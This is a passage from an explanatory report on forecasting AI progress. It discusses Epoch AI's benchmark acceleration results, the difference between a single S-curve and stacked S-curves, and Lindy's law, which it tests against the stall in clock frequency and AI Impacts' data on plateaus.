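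Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines described them best, one for models with reasoning and one for models without it. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

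The result counts against a single S-curve. An S-curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start and reaches half its initial value at the inflection point, so it can't rise partway through. If performance is the product of two S-curves, its percentage growth rate can rise when the second one takes off. Early in the second curve, stacked S-curves would look roughly like two lines with a jump between them.

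Epoch AI's test was not designed to find a plateau, however. None of the eight trend shapes it compared was an S-curve, and only the two that allowed separate straight lines could show a slowdown. The three measures that accelerated also mostly cover mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

### Will a trend last as long again?

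For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander recommends assuming that it will probably last about as long again as it already has. This rule is often called Lindy's law.

The rule follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let u be the share of its life that has already passed. Then u is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend has lasted a years so far, its total life is a/u. It will last at least r more years if a/u is at least a + r, which happens when u is no more than a/(a + r). Therefore

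chance of lasting at least r more years = a / (a + r)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, seven years ago. Under this formula, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22%. The chance reaches 50% when the remaining time equals the trend's age, so the median is seven more years. Alexander also calls this the average, but the formula's average is infinite because the probability that the trend survives falls too slowly over time.

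The answer depends heavily on when the trend began, and the rule gives no help with that.

| Starting point | Years so far | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, late 2024 | 2 | 50% | 83% |
| Alexander's date, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 59% |
| Steady growth in training compute, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 38% |

All three dates are reasonable. Someone who sees reasoning as a new S-curve would choose the first, and someone who sees it as part of one long trend would choose the last.

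### Testing the rule on clock frequency

By 2004, clock frequency had been rising for about 25 years. Under the rule, the trend had a 2/(25 + 2) chance, or about 7%, of ending within two years, but it ended almost at once.

That single miss is little evidence about whether the rule's probabilities are right, since an event with a 7% chance should happen about once in 14 tries. Clock frequency is also in this report because it stalled, and the rule will look wrong for any long trend if we test it just before the trend stalls. In 1990, when the clock frequency trend was 11 years old, the rule would have given a 15% chance of it ending within two years, and the trend continued.

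A fair test of the rule would apply it to many trends on random dates. AI Impacts' figures for 11 series allow a crude comparison. Across about 460 combined years of progress, 18 plateaus began, counting short ones as well as long ones. That implies a 7.5% chance of a plateau beginning in any two years. If the risk doesn't depend on a trend's age, this figure applies to both clock frequency and AI. It almost matches the rule's estimate for clock frequency but is only a third of its estimate for AI. The 11 series are too few and too unusual to show whether older trends are safer.

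The miss does show how much information the rule ignores. The Pentium 4 of 2004 used 115 watts. With the voltage stuck, two more generations of smaller, faster transistors would have taken a chip of the same size to about 460 watts. An engineer who knew this would have put the chance of a stall far above the rule's 7%. A forecast of 70% would have given the stall almost ten times the probability that the rule did.

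Alexander agrees that understanding a process is the best way to forecast it, and offers the rule only for processes we don't understand. But experts can think they understand a process when they don't. The heat limit on chips held, but the supposed limit on optical lithography depended on things chipmakers could change.

For AI, forecasters know what data centres cost and roughly how quickly companies can build them. They know much less about how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, or why larger models work better. They have no way to calculate when researchers will find the next method after reasoning.
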